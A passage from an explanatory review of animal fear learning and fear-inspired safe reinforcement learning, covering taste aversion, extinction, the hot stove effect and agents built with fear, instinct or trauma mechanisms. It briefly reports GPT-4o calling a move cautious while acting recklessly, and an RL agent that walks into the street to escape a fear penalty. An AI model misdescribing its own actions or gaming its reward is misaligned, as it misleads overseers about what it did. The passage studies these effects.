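Seligman blamed the sauce, not the restaurant or the other guests. Rats are selective in a similar way. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) traces the discovery of this selectivity to John Garcia's work on low doses of radiation. Garcia and his colleagues noticed that rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came from plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. They suspected that the water tasted slightly different. When they sweetened the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats' drinking fell much further.

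Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, then tested which cues rats connect with which harms. Each lick at a spout gave the rat sweetened water and set off a light and a noise. Afterwards, radiation or a lithium injection made one group ill, while another group received foot shocks. When the taste was tested separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste far more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

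This reversal is a problem for the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In the rule's full form, α is the product of two numbers, one for how noticeable the cue is and one for how strong the outcome is. If ill rats learn more about the taste than about the light, the taste must have the higher cue number. But then shocked rats should learn more about the taste too. To fit the results, the rule needs a separate learning rate for each *pair* of cue and outcome, which amounts to an inherited expectation about what causes what. Psychologists call the associations favored by this expectation *prepared*.

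Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought it used too many treatments and others too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as cues, and the animals again associated shock with size and illness with taste.

Both experiments lacked control groups, which was a real weakness. A shock might make a rat wary of any light or noise for a while, and illness might make it wary of any taste, even if the rat had learned no connection between them. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. The wariness of lights and noises was gone five minutes after a shock, and the wariness of tastes was gone six hours after the lithium.

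They then designed an experiment in which these effects could not affect the results. Each rat had one conditioning trial, in which its licks produced either a light or the taste of saccharin, followed by shock or illness. The next day it received the other harm without the cue, so every conditioned rat had experienced both shock and illness. The test came four days later.

| Cue | What followed it | Avoidance of the cue in the test |
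|---|---|---|
| Light | shock | almost complete |
| Light | illness | none detected |
| Saccharin | shock | none detected |
| Saccharin | illness | almost complete |

Rats can learn to avoid a taste paired with shock, but only under very different conditions from those in which they learn to avoid a taste paired with sickness. They can also connect a flavour with sickness that starts four to six hours later, a delay too long for other kinds of conditioning.

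Preparedness makes learning from one event less risky. Suppose twenty equally noticeable cues are present when an animal falls ill. An unprepared learner that follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule divides associative strength evenly among them, so no cue ever exceeds 0.05 out of a maximum of 1. If the animal can associate illness only with the two flavours among the twenty cues, each can reach 0.5. But the animal will then blame a flavour even when something else, such as flu, caused the illness.

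### How far a fear spreads

No two dangers look exactly alike, so a fear is useful only if it spreads to similar cues. The Rescorla-Wagner rule produces this *generalisation* if each cue is treated as a set of features, each with its own learned fear. Suppose a tone has ten features, and training gives each a fear of 0.1. A new tone that shares seven of these features then produces a fear of 0.7, and one that shares two produces 0.2. Animals likewise freeze less the more a test tone differs from the one they learned to fear.

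An animal's senses determine which dangers it treats as similar. Marvin Nachman reported in 1963 that rats made ill by lithium chloride later avoided ordinary salt too, which tastes much the same but did them no harm. The opposite error is more dangerous. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes wartime research by Rzóska, who fed rats a poisoned bait. The survivors had learned to fear the food rather than the poison, so they refused the same bait but readily ate the same poison in a different food.

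Likewise, after falling from a kerb, the landing robot will be more cautious near stairwells only if it represents both as a sudden drop in the floor, rather than the kerb as grey stone and the stairwell as a dark opening.

### Why extinguished fears return

If the tone keeps sounding without a shock, the mouse gradually stops freezing, which is called *extinction*. Extinguished fear can return even if the tone and shock never occur together again, although the Rescorla-Wagner rule takes V back to zero when the tone is the only cue. The fear can return in a different place (*renewal*), with the passage of time (*spontaneous recovery*), or after a shock without the tone (*reinstatement*). Gregory Quirk extinguished a fear in rats, left separate groups in their home cages for up to 14 days, and found that the groups that waited longer froze more when tested.

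The rule can explain renewal if the cage also counts as a cue. Suppose a mouse has learned to fear the tone fully in one cage, and researchers then play the tone without shocks in a second cage. The tone and the second cage are both present, so every correction changes the fear linked to both, with a learning rate of 0.2 for each.

| Harmless tones in the second cage | Tone | Second cage | Total fear |
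|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.01 |

After ten tones the mouse is calm because the second cage has become a safety signal that cancels its remaining fear of the tone. Learning then stops because there is almost no prediction error, so half of the original association survives. If the mouse hears the tone in a third cage, which is not a safety signal, its fear jumps to 0.50. Experiments have confirmed that the place where extinction happens becomes a safety signal.

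This explanation is incomplete. In one design, researchers extinguish two cues in two different cages, then test each cue in the other's cage. Both cages should be equally reassuring, yet some fear returns, so the animals must also have learned about particular combinations of cue and place. Spontaneous recovery requires a further assumption, for instance that safety signals fade with time, because the basic rule predicts no change in fear while a rat sits in its home cage.

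The return of fear is a problem for therapists, whose patients can relapse when they leave the clinic. For an animal exploring new ground it seems sensible, since a tone that proved harmless in one place may still mean danger in another. If an RL agent stores only one number per action, a run of harmless trials overwrites its old estimate, and it keeps no record of the danger to use elsewhere.

### The hot stove effect

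Extinction requires the animal to meet the cue again, and a frightened animal that is free to leave may never do so. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March named the *hot stove effect* after this remark and showed that it arises in any learner that repeats what went well and drops what went badly, even one with no dislike of risk.

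Suppose a bird has a familiar patch that yields 1 berry per visit. A new patch yields 3 berries on half of visits and none on the other half, an average of 1.5. The bird tries the new patch and keeps returning as long as its average there is at least 1. Half of the birds that follow this rule find nothing on the first visit and leave. Some of the others leave later, after a run of empty visits. About 62% of the birds abandon the better patch for good (the exact share is (√5 − 1)/2).

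These birds never discover their mistake, like the landing robot that started with low estimates, so only pessimistic errors last. The bias works against variable options in particular, because no bird would leave the new patch if it yielded a steady 1.5 berries. An observer could easily mistake these birds for risk-averse ones, which adds a third explanation for timidity to the two that Shen and Dayan could not separate in their mice.

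Denrell and March found that slower learning weakens the effect. If the bird starts with an estimate of 1.5 and moves it only a fifth of the way towards each outcome, one empty visit lowers the estimate to 1.2 and the bird returns. A second empty visit lowers it to 0.96 and the bird stays away. But a slow learner also returns more often to a patch that is in fact bad, which does little harm if the bird finds an empty branch but may kill it if it meets a hawk. Learning danger from a single event therefore protects an animal well, but it is also the surest way to acquire lasting false fears.

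### When withdrawal is the wrong move

Fear can also stop an animal from taking an action that would protect it. In signalled avoidance experiments, a rat can prevent a shock by moving when it hears a warning. In one experiment, about a quarter of the rats failed because they froze.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, proposed that this kind of interference is useful while an animal is still learning, provided that it weakens later. Their simulated agent has an ordinary instrumental system, which learns a value Q(s, a) for each action from rewards and punishments combined. Alongside it, a Pavlovian system keeps a separate account of pain. It takes only the negative part of each reward R,

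p = −min(R, 0),

and learns how much pain to expect from each state:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α[p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s)].

Estimating pain separately matters because a reward can offset it in a combined value. If a corridor inflicts 0.5 of pain and leads to a reward of 1, its combined value is about 0.5, so it looks attractive, but the pain estimate, V_p, is still about 0.5.

A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets how much the fear counts. The agent's tendency to choose an action is

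(1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV_p(s) for withdrawal, and

(1 − ω)Q(s, a) for everything else.

The agent usually picks the action with the higher score. Suppose Q is 0.6 for going forward and 0.2 for withdrawing, and the expected pain is 0.5.

| ω | Score for going forward | Score for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

At 0.1 the agent still favours the better action. Above about 0.44, fear wins.

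In the flexible version of the model, ω depends on how surprising events have recently been. The agent keeps a running average Ω of the absolute size of its prediction errors δ,

Ω ← (1 − α_Ωα)Ω + α_Ωα|δ|,

and sets ω = min(κΩ, 1), where α_Ω controls how quickly the average responds and κ converts it to a weight. Psychologists call a running average of this kind *associability*. Early in learning, errors are large and fear counts for more. As the agent learns to predict what happens, fear loses its influence.

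### Pain and steps in a grid world

Mahajan and colleagues tested the model in a small grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach a reward of 1 in the opposite corner, and some squares on the way inflicted a pain of 0.1. On 10% of moves the agent slipped sideways. Each agent learned over 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages of ten runs. The researchers measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps.

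| Weight on fear | Total pain | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ω = 0.1 | more than at 0.5 | fewer than at 0.5 |
| Fixed, ω = 0.5 | least of the three fixed weights | more than at 0.1 |
| Fixed, ω = 0.9 | high | high |
| Flexible | almost as little as at 0.5 | far fewer than at 0.5 or 0.9 |

With a weight of 0.9, the agent was so fearful that it lost track of the goal. Episodes ended only at the goal, so the agent kept wandering and slipped onto painful squares. The flexible weight fell during learning but levelled off at 0.42 because the slips never became predictable.

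A second grid offered three routes with different amounts of pain. The highest fixed weight kept the agent mostly on the longest, painless route, and the value of the goal spread poorly through the squares it rarely entered, which is a simulated example of the hot stove effect. When the researchers moved the goal halfway through training in the first grid, the agent with a flexible weight found it efficiently, while one with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept behaving as it had before the move.

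Mahajan and colleagues also simulated chronic pain by letting the agent stay still but suffer repeated pain if it did. With a constant fear of moving, the agent often stayed in pain, while the flexible agent escaped. They suggest that the problem in anxiety and chronic pain may be a failure to reduce fear once the world becomes predictable, rather than fear that is always too strong.

These results show only that a good setting exists, which is all the researchers claim. They chose α_Ω and κ separately for each grid by trying many combinations, which a robot in a real building could not do without damage. The agent also needed to know which moves count as withdrawal. It learned this beforehand in the same grid, from random starting points and with punishments only. That stage stands in for evolution, and the pain the agent received during it is not included in the totals.

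The simulations also do not show whether the fear system is necessary. In comments published with Mahajan and colleagues' paper, one reviewer pointed out that an ordinary learner might do as well if it gave punishments more weight. The researchers did not run that comparison. They replied that they do not claim the fear system is necessary, and that it may be how the brain implements greater sensitivity to punishment.

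### Touching virtual jellyfish

To look for a flexible weight in people, Mahajan and colleagues put 28 healthy volunteers in virtual reality headsets. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours, and the participant had about two seconds to touch it or draw back. The wrong choice usually led to an electric shock at 80% of the strongest level the person was willing to tolerate throughout the experiment.

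| Colour | First 120 trials | Last 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | touching is right | touching is right |
| 2 | withdrawing is right | withdrawing is right |
| 3 | shock on half the trials, whatever the choice | touching is right |
| 4 | shock on half the trials, whatever the choice | withdrawing is right |

When there was a right choice, it avoided the shock 80% of the time, and the wrong choice did so 20% of the time. Participants received an average of 89 shocks, compared with the 120 expected from random choices.

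If the theory holds, people should withdraw too often and too quickly, and this bias should shrink once all four colours have become controllable. Neither effect was statistically significant when measured directly. The bias narrowly missed significance in choices (p = 0.0504), with p = 0.09 in reaction times. For its decline over the session, p was 0.76 in choices and 0.15 in reaction times. The researchers attribute these results to noise, because their measure does not distinguish fearful withdrawals from random ones.

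Support for the theory comes from fitting models to the same data. The scores below estimate each model's error in predicting new data, so lower is better.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| Adding a general leaning towards touching or withdrawing | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| Adding a fixed weight on fear | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
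| Making the weight flexible | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the general tendency, which for most people was to touch the jellyfish and has nothing to do with learned fear. Adding a fixed weight on fear barely helped, but letting that weight vary improved the scores by a further 84 and 91 points. This is moderate evidence that something like a fear bias changed during the session.

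The experiment is weaker evidence that uncertainty caused the change. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so anything else that changes with time, such as growing used to the shocks, could have a similar effect. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would also include colours that become less predictable. In the first half, the shocks from colours 3 and 4 were both unpredictable and uncontrollable, so the effects of the two can't be separated, and other research suggests that control matters more. Recordings of skin conductance and brain activity might have helped to identify fear, but movement made them unusable.

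The task also offered no reward for approaching, so participants never had to weigh a gain against a danger, which is the conflict the theory is about. They had also agreed to tolerate the shocks. An experiment like this cannot show how people explore when a mistake could injure them.

### Dangers that are certain and severe

The flexible rule reduces the influence of fear as events become predictable, even when those events are terrible. Suppose a robot can reach a reward of 6 by crossing a hotplate that always burns it, with a penalty of 5. Going forward has a Q of about 1, withdrawing has a Q of 0, and the expected pain is 5. While ω is 0.4, going forward scores 0.6 and withdrawing scores 2, so the robot usually stays away. Once it can predict both the burn and the reward, its prediction errors shrink towards zero, and so does ω. When ω reaches 0.1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the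 robot usually crosses. The Pavlovian system still expects a pain of 5, but this has little effect on the choice.

That is reasonable if rewards can make up for burns, but it is a poor rule if each burn does lasting damage. Mahajan and colleagues argue that a separate memory of pain puts a soft limit on losses, and they illustrate this with a maze in which fearful agents give up a large reward behind a painful stretch. But those agents had fixed weights, which do not fade.

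The rule is also weakest at the start, when an explorer knows least. In the grid world, the researchers started Ω at zero because they had no principled way to choose another value. The expected pain also started at zero. With their settings, an unexpected pain of 0.1 raises ω from 0 to only about 0.04. An unexpected reward of 1 raises it to 0.39, because the average includes pleasant surprises as well as painful ones.

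The closest test of severe danger used a simulated predator that killed the agent, ending the episode and deducting 1 point. With suitable settings, the flexible rule still balanced pain and steps. But the agent started over after each death, and the researchers acknowledged that it had no model of how the predator moved. The reviewer who asked about heavier punishments concluded that the model helps against excessive total pain "but not instantaneous destruction", and suggested ruling out any plan whose expected loss exceeds a fixed threshold. That limit would apply no matter how predictable the loss became.

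Lagrangian methods in safe RL respond to repeated harm in the opposite way. They keep raising the penalty on harm, λ, as long as the agent exceeds its harm limit, whether or not the harm is surprising. If the robot burned itself on the hotplate every day, λ would rise until the burns stopped, while ω would fall towards zero.

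## Tests of fear-like mechanisms in artificial agents

Mahajan and colleagues tested their fear system in small grids. Other researchers have built mechanisms they call fear, instinct or trauma into agents that play video games, cross mazes and drive simulated cars. Some of these mechanisms change what an agent can learn, while others are familiar penalties described in biological terms. Few of the experiments include a standard safe-RL method for comparison, so it is often hard to tell how much the biological ideas helped.

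### Agents that forget what killed them

An agent can forget a danger because it has become good at avoiding it. A *deep Q-network* (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, trains on a store of its past experiences. As the agent gets safer, disasters make up less and less of the store, and further training overwrites what the network learned from them. The agent then repeats the disaster and has to learn to avoid it again.

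*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes a deep Q-network (DQN) controlling a simulated player on a hill. The player receives more reward per step the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the top edge. To survive, it only has to turn back above a certain height. The DQN soon learned to keep the player alive, but with further training it began to walk uphill from every position, and the player kept dying.

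Their remedy was a second network, the *fear model*. Whenever the agent dies, the last few states before its death go into a danger store, which keeps them permanently, and the earlier states go into a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both and learns F(s), the probability that state s leads to death within a few steps. The DQN then moves its estimate for the last action towards

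r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

leaving out the discount factor. Here λ is a fixed number that sets the strength of the fear. On the hill it was 40, so even a 10% chance of death within five steps took 4 off the target, when no step could earn more than 1. All the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary DQN its deaths more often did not help.

Fear also has to start early enough. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, some agents kept failing because their fear model reacted only in the last five steps, when it was too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps. On three Atari games, the agents with fear earned more reward than the plain DQN. They died less often in *Asteroids* but about as often in *Seaquest*.

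The fear model closely resembles the safety critic, and it was motivated by the tendency of neural networks to forget rather than by neuroscience. Still, its permanent danger store keeps a record of old dangers, much as animals do after fear extinction. The store starts empty, so the agent has to die before it can learn what to fear. *Visceral Machines* (2018) proposed an earlier warning, modelled on the bodily arousal that people feel when danger is close.

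### An instinct trained in advance

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, gave the agent its fear before it started the task. Their agent has two networks. The policy network proposes an action, and the instinct network, which sees both the situation and the proposal, produces an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1. The agent carries out

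m × (policy's action) + (1 − m) × (instinct's action).

If the policy proposes moving forward at 0.1, the instinct proposes reversing at 0.1 and m is 0.2, the agent reverses at 0.06.

The researchers first trained a policy to reach a goal in a world without hazards. They then froze that policy, added hazards and trained the instinct to protect it. At each step the instinct's reward was

(1 − 100h) × m × progress × 15,

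where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the agent moves 0.02 closer to the goal. If the instinct leaves the policy in full control (m = 1), it earns 0.3 on safe ground and loses 29.7 in a hazard. It therefore does best to step in only when there is danger. Finally, the researchers attached the trained instinct to an untrained policy, which had to learn a new task.

On a task that involved pressing buttons among hazards, the agent with an instinct had a median of 608 collisions over 300 training rounds of 215 episodes, or about one collision per hundred episodes. Constrained methods averaged 25 collisions per episode on the original version of the task, but the comparison is loose because Grbic and Risi had changed the agent's sensors. They ran only two baselines themselves, both using PPO without an instinct. One started untrained, and the other had already practised among hazards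 on the earlier task. The practised agent collided less than the untrained one but much more than the agent with an instinct.

Both agents in that last comparison had prior experience of hazards, so the result suggests that keeping the instinct in a separate network helps, probably because learning the new task cannot overwrite it. The biological idea of a fixed, inherited reaction was therefore of some use here, although Recovery RL, published the same year, uses a similar division without drawing on biology. The 608 collisions exclude those from training the instinct, which took another 64,500 episodes. The method also assumes that hazards look the same in every task.

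### Mice and an agent in the same maze

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of animal and artificial caution. Eight thirsty mice crossed a six-sided arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them. If the robot could see the mouse, it drove towards it. Otherwise, it searched a randomly chosen hidden spot. When the robot came within a tenth of the arena's width of the mouse, this counted as a capture and the robot fired a blast of air.

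The researchers built a simulated copy of the arena for an RL agent called TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Like the mice, the agent could see the robot only when nothing blocked its view. It received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal uncaught and −1 for an air blast.

The mice reached the goal without being caught on 86% of trips, and the agent trained with TD-MPC2 did so on about 80%. The agent went almost straight to the goal and used only 21.3% of the arena. The mice visited 77% of it, often waited near the entrance, and mostly kept close to the walls. They also avoided the robot after a single air blast, whereas the agent needed several. Agents trained with two other RL algorithms ended up just as reckless.

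Han and colleagues conclude that RL agents lack an instinct for self-preservation, but their agent's penalty for being caught was exactly as large as its reward for reaching the goal. With those values, an agent that could stay out of the arena and earn nothing should still go in whenever its chance of capture was below 50%. The researchers made the reward and penalty equal because the water and air blasts given to mice are both mild. A mouse may still react to a pursuer as though much more were at stake, since its ancestors had to escape from real predators.

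The rewards do not explain everything, though. An 80% success rate is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per trip, and an 86% rate is worth 0.72. The mice took about seven steps more than the agent, but at the agent's discount factor of 0.995, this delay only reduces the 0.72 to about 0.70. Even an agent with no special fear of capture would therefore have done better on a route as safe as the mice's. Either the agent failed to find one, or the mice's routes were no safer in the simulator.

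### Trauma as a larger penalty

The researchers then tried to make the agent behave more like a mouse. Their first modification, the *Trauma-Inspired Safety Buffer*, changes how the agent replays its experiences. It can fill a chosen share of each training batch with bad experiences (half worked best in a short experiment), and it multiplies the penalty in those experiences by 200. In the longer experiments, they relied mainly on the larger penalties.

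Because the agent learns from replayed experiences, this has the same effect as setting the penalty for capture at −200 from the start. The agent should now enter the arena only if the chance of capture is below about 0.5%, rather than 50%. Such a change would make any RL agent more cautious, whether or not it was based on a theory of trauma. A standard method that replays important experiences more often, without changing the penalty, had hardly affected the agent's behaviour. Similarly, replaying deaths more often had not helped the DQN on the hill.

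The agent took more varied routes and kept closer to the walls with the larger penalty, but it still did not wait at the entrance. Penalising it for every surprising state did not make it wait either, and undid some of the benefit of the first change. The researchers suggest that a penalty on all surprises also discourages useful ones, such as a move from danger to safety.

### Variance is not the same as uncertainty

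What did produce waiting was a penalty on the variance of the action values. The agent moves its estimate towards

r + γ[Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Var_a Q(s′, a)],

where π(s′) is the action its policy would choose next and α sets the size of the penalty. The variance measures how much the estimated values of the available actions differ from one another. It rises sharply when the robot appears, because some moves then lead to escape and others to capture.

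This variance measures how much the exits' estimated values differ, although Han and colleagues describe it as the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the landing robot knows its surroundings perfectly, and its four exits are worth 10, 0, 0 and −100. The variance is about 2,019, so with α at 0.1 the penalty still lowers the landing's value by about 202 points. On a landing it has never seen, the robot may estimate every exit at 0. The variance is then zero and there is no penalty, even though the robot knows least about this landing.

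The penalty is better understood as a measure of how bad a wrong move could be. That can be a useful warning, but it differs from SOOPER's penalty on disagreement between predictions. The researchers calculated a single variance across 400 possible actions and five value networks. Disagreement between the networks, which does indicate uncertainty, therefore contributed to the penalty, but the researchers did not test it separately.

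### More like a mouse, but perhaps no safer

With both changes, the agent resembled the mice much more closely.

| | Mice | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with places the mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Trips with waiting near the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per trip | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Reached the goal uncaught | 86% | about 80% | not reported |

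The last row matters most for safe exploration. Han and colleagues do not report how often the robot caught the modified agent, and a slower trip gives the robot more time to catch the agent. If the risk per step stayed the same, doubling the length of a trip would raise the chance of capture from 20% to 36%. The agent's caution would have to halve the risk per step to keep that chance at 20%.

The overlap score does not fill this gap, because it records only whether the agent and the mice visited the same places, not how often or in what manner. The mice visited 77% of the arena, so an agent that visited all of it would score at least 77% on the usual definitions of overlap, however often the robot caught it. The researchers warn that averaging several runs can exaggerate how much an agent explores, since each run may keep to a different narrow route. Yet their comparison with mice uses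 trips from two modified agents, trained with different values of α.

They call the method a proof of concept, and report that training was unstable and that cautious behaviour emerged only under particular settings. A fairer test of the biologically inspired mechanism would add two agents to the same arena, one with an ordinary penalty of −200 and one with a Lagrangian limit on captures. Counting captures both during and after training would show which agent explored most safely.

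The paper also includes a few trials, limited by cost, in which GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, steered the simulated mouse. It set off at once, though it described its move as cautious, and dodged the robot only when the robot was in view. The prompt asked for exactly one small step each turn and did not mention waiting, so the model's failure to wait is weak evidence of recklessness. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so these trials are little evidence about current models.

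### Learning fear from someone else's examples

Both the fear model and the modified mouse agent learn from their own disasters. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) instead gave an agent examples of danger in advance. The agent had to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent received no signal that this was bad.

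The researchers trained a network with a memory to distinguish 38 short image sequences that approached the street from 38 that did not. During exploration, the network compared the agent's last three views with these stored examples, and the agent received a negative reward if the views were similar enough to the dangerous ones. At a low threshold, even a vague similarity triggered the penalty, while higher thresholds required a closer match. The baselines were ordinary PPO and an earlier fear method that used single images. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps.

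| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

At the middle threshold the agent lasted about 18% longer than without fear, but it almost never reached the goal. An agent that only turned on the spot would have lasted all 150 steps. An earlier method that started from a known good policy had earned an average of 0.769 on the task, which Sanchez and colleagues treat as an upper bound. They did not test a standard safe-RL method.

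The single-image method failed because its fear penalty never switched off, subtracting about half a point per step. The agent could stop this penalty only by ending the episode, so it scored better by walking into the street quickly. An animal cannot relieve its fear by dying, but a reward-maximising agent will end the episode by dying unless the penalty for death is larger than the penalty for continued fear.

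The biology suggested a useful source of information, because the agent could have a fear-like response to the street without having entered it. It is less clear whether the memory network was needed, since an ordinary image classifier trained on the same 76 sequences might have done as well.

### Fear and curiosity in driving agents

Several groups have built fear-like mechanisms into autonomous vehicles. *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces FNI-RL, a method modelled on the amygdala. The driving agent keeps its predicted fear within a limit while an adversary tries to increase that fear. *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines fear with curiosity. The agent restricts its actions near likely hazards but still explores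 unknown areas, and it chooses which experiences to replay by how threatening and unfamiliar they are. Hu, Mo and colleagues report faster learning and higher success rates in simulation and on real ground.

A newer system called SAGE spells out one way to combine the two signals. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, define fear as

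F = β × (predicted chance of a violation) + (1 − β) × (uncertainty of the prediction).

If fear exceeds a threshold τ, an expert takes the wheel, and the agent later learns from what the expert did. The threshold depends on C, the error in the agent's latest prediction of what would happen next, which the researchers call curiosity:

τ = τ_max − ρ(C)(τ_max − τ_min),

where ρ rescales C to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose τ_max is 0.6 and τ_min is 0.2. In a familiar place, where ρ is 0, a fear of 0.4 leaves the agent in control. In a very unfamiliar one, where ρ is 1, the same fear hands control to the expert.

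The name "curiosity" is misleading, because this signal makes the agent more cautious around unfamiliar things, whereas an animal's curiosity draws it towards them. The signal is closer to neophobia, and it resembles Mahajan and colleagues' flexible fear weight, which rises with recent surprise. The rest of SAGE's design is familiar from safe RL. It hands over control much as SOOPER does, and it trains its policy with a Lagrangian penalty in which fear replaces cost.

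In simulated traffic based on recordings from the self-driving company Waymo, SAGE had far fewer collisions after training than the alternatives. The figures below are for 100 test scenarios, averaged over five runs. SAC and TD3 are standard RL algorithms with no added safety mechanism.

| Method | Collisions in recorded traffic | Collisions in deliberately risky traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% |
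| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

These are large differences, but SAGE also learned from the rescues of a separately trained expert, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of fear from that of expert help. A useful control would be an agent that calls the same expert whenever an ordinary safety critic predicts trouble.

### Two neurotransmitters and a brake

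Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, borrow much more from the brain. Their agent imagines several steps ahead and calculates fear with nearly the same formula as SAGE, from predicted collision risk and uncertainty about the car's future state. Fear then feeds two running totals named after neurotransmitters. Noradrenaline rises with fear and serotonin with its absence:

N ← η_N N + γ_N F,

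S ← η_S S + γ_S(1 − F).

The η terms set how quickly each total fades, and the γ terms set how strongly it responds. When serotonin outweighs noradrenaline in a weighted comparison, a long-term policy drives, with a Lagrangian limit on expected fear. When noradrenaline outweighs serotonin, an emergency policy takes over and adjusts each action to provide the braking that nearby cars require.

The researchers compared Brain-SAD with 14 other methods at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The table shows five of the 15. In the simpler scene, one car suddenly turned into the agent's path, and in the harder scene two did. Time to collision is how long the agent's car would take to hit another at its current speed, so a lower number means a smaller safety margin.

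| Method | Success, simpler scene | Success, harder scene | Median time to collision, simpler scene | Median time to collision, harder scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-SAD | 97.56% | 97.11% | 1.00 s | 1.10 s |
| Iso-Dream++ | 97.29% | 94.44% | 1.14 s | 1.57 s |
| Hybrid-Driving | 97.11% | 95.78% | 1.71 s | 1.40 s |
| SafeAuto | 96.67% | 96.67% | 1.65 s | 1.31 s |
| FNI-RL | 96.67% | 93.48% | 0.85 s | 1.14 s |

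Brain-SAD had the highest success rate in both scenes, but its lead was small. Over three training rounds of 150 episodes per scene, it succeeded in about one more episode than the runner-up in the simpler scene and two more in the harder one. Although the system is built on fear, it drove closer to other cars than most of its rivals did, and Rong and colleagues describe its driving as somewhat aggressive but acceptable.

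Tests that removed parts of the system show that predicting danger helped. In the simpler scene, the long-term policy on its own succeeded in 97.33% of episodes with the fear cost and 93.56% without it. The emergency policy on its own succeeded in 93.33% with its fear-based limits and 82.00% without them. But those parts are a penalty on predicted harm and a rule about braking, and engineers already use both without reference to the brain.

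The neurotransmitters are the more distinctive borrowing from biology, but there is less evidence for them. When the researchers removed the imagined future, which made the choice between the two policies close to random, success fell only from 97.56% to 96.00%. They did not test a version that replaced the two totals with a fixed cut-off on predicted fear, which would have shown whether the neurotransmitters added anything. None of the 14 methods they compared with Brain-SAD was a standard constrained algorithm such as CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, although they justify Brain-SAD by arguing that existing constraints adapt too little to the situation.

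## Curiosity in animals and novelty bonuses in agents

A wary animal still has to learn about its surroundings, so something must draw it towards what it does not know. Shen and Dayan gave their model mouse a pool of exploration bonus, but a fitted bonus does not show that animals value information. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the animal cannot use the information to gain anything.

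### Monkeys that choose early news

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds after choosing, the monkey received a big or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. One colour led to a shape that showed how big the drink would be, and the other led to a shape unrelated to the drink's size. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

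Perhaps advance notice let the monkeys prepare their mouths and enjoy the water more. In a second version, both colours provided the information before the drink, one immediately and the other after a delay. The monkeys still preferred to get it immediately, and when the researchers swapped the colours' meanings, the monkeys switched colours.

The researchers also recorded 47 presumed dopamine neurons. Many responded more to the target that signaled upcoming information, just as they did to a cue that predicted a big drink. The response was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference.

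These monkeys may have chosen the informative target because they enjoyed good news more than they disliked bad news, rather than because they wanted knowledge itself. Suppose the cue for a big drink feels like +3, the cue for a small one like −1 and a meaningless cue like 0. The informative target is then worth +1 on average, even to a monkey that does not mind uncertainty. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their data cannot rule out this kind of explanation. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops a version in which anticipating a reward is itself enjoyable and good news increases that enjoyment. The difference matters for safety because an animal that seeks information only to enjoy good news has little reason to find out whether a predator is nearby.

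### Monkeys and mice that seek new objects

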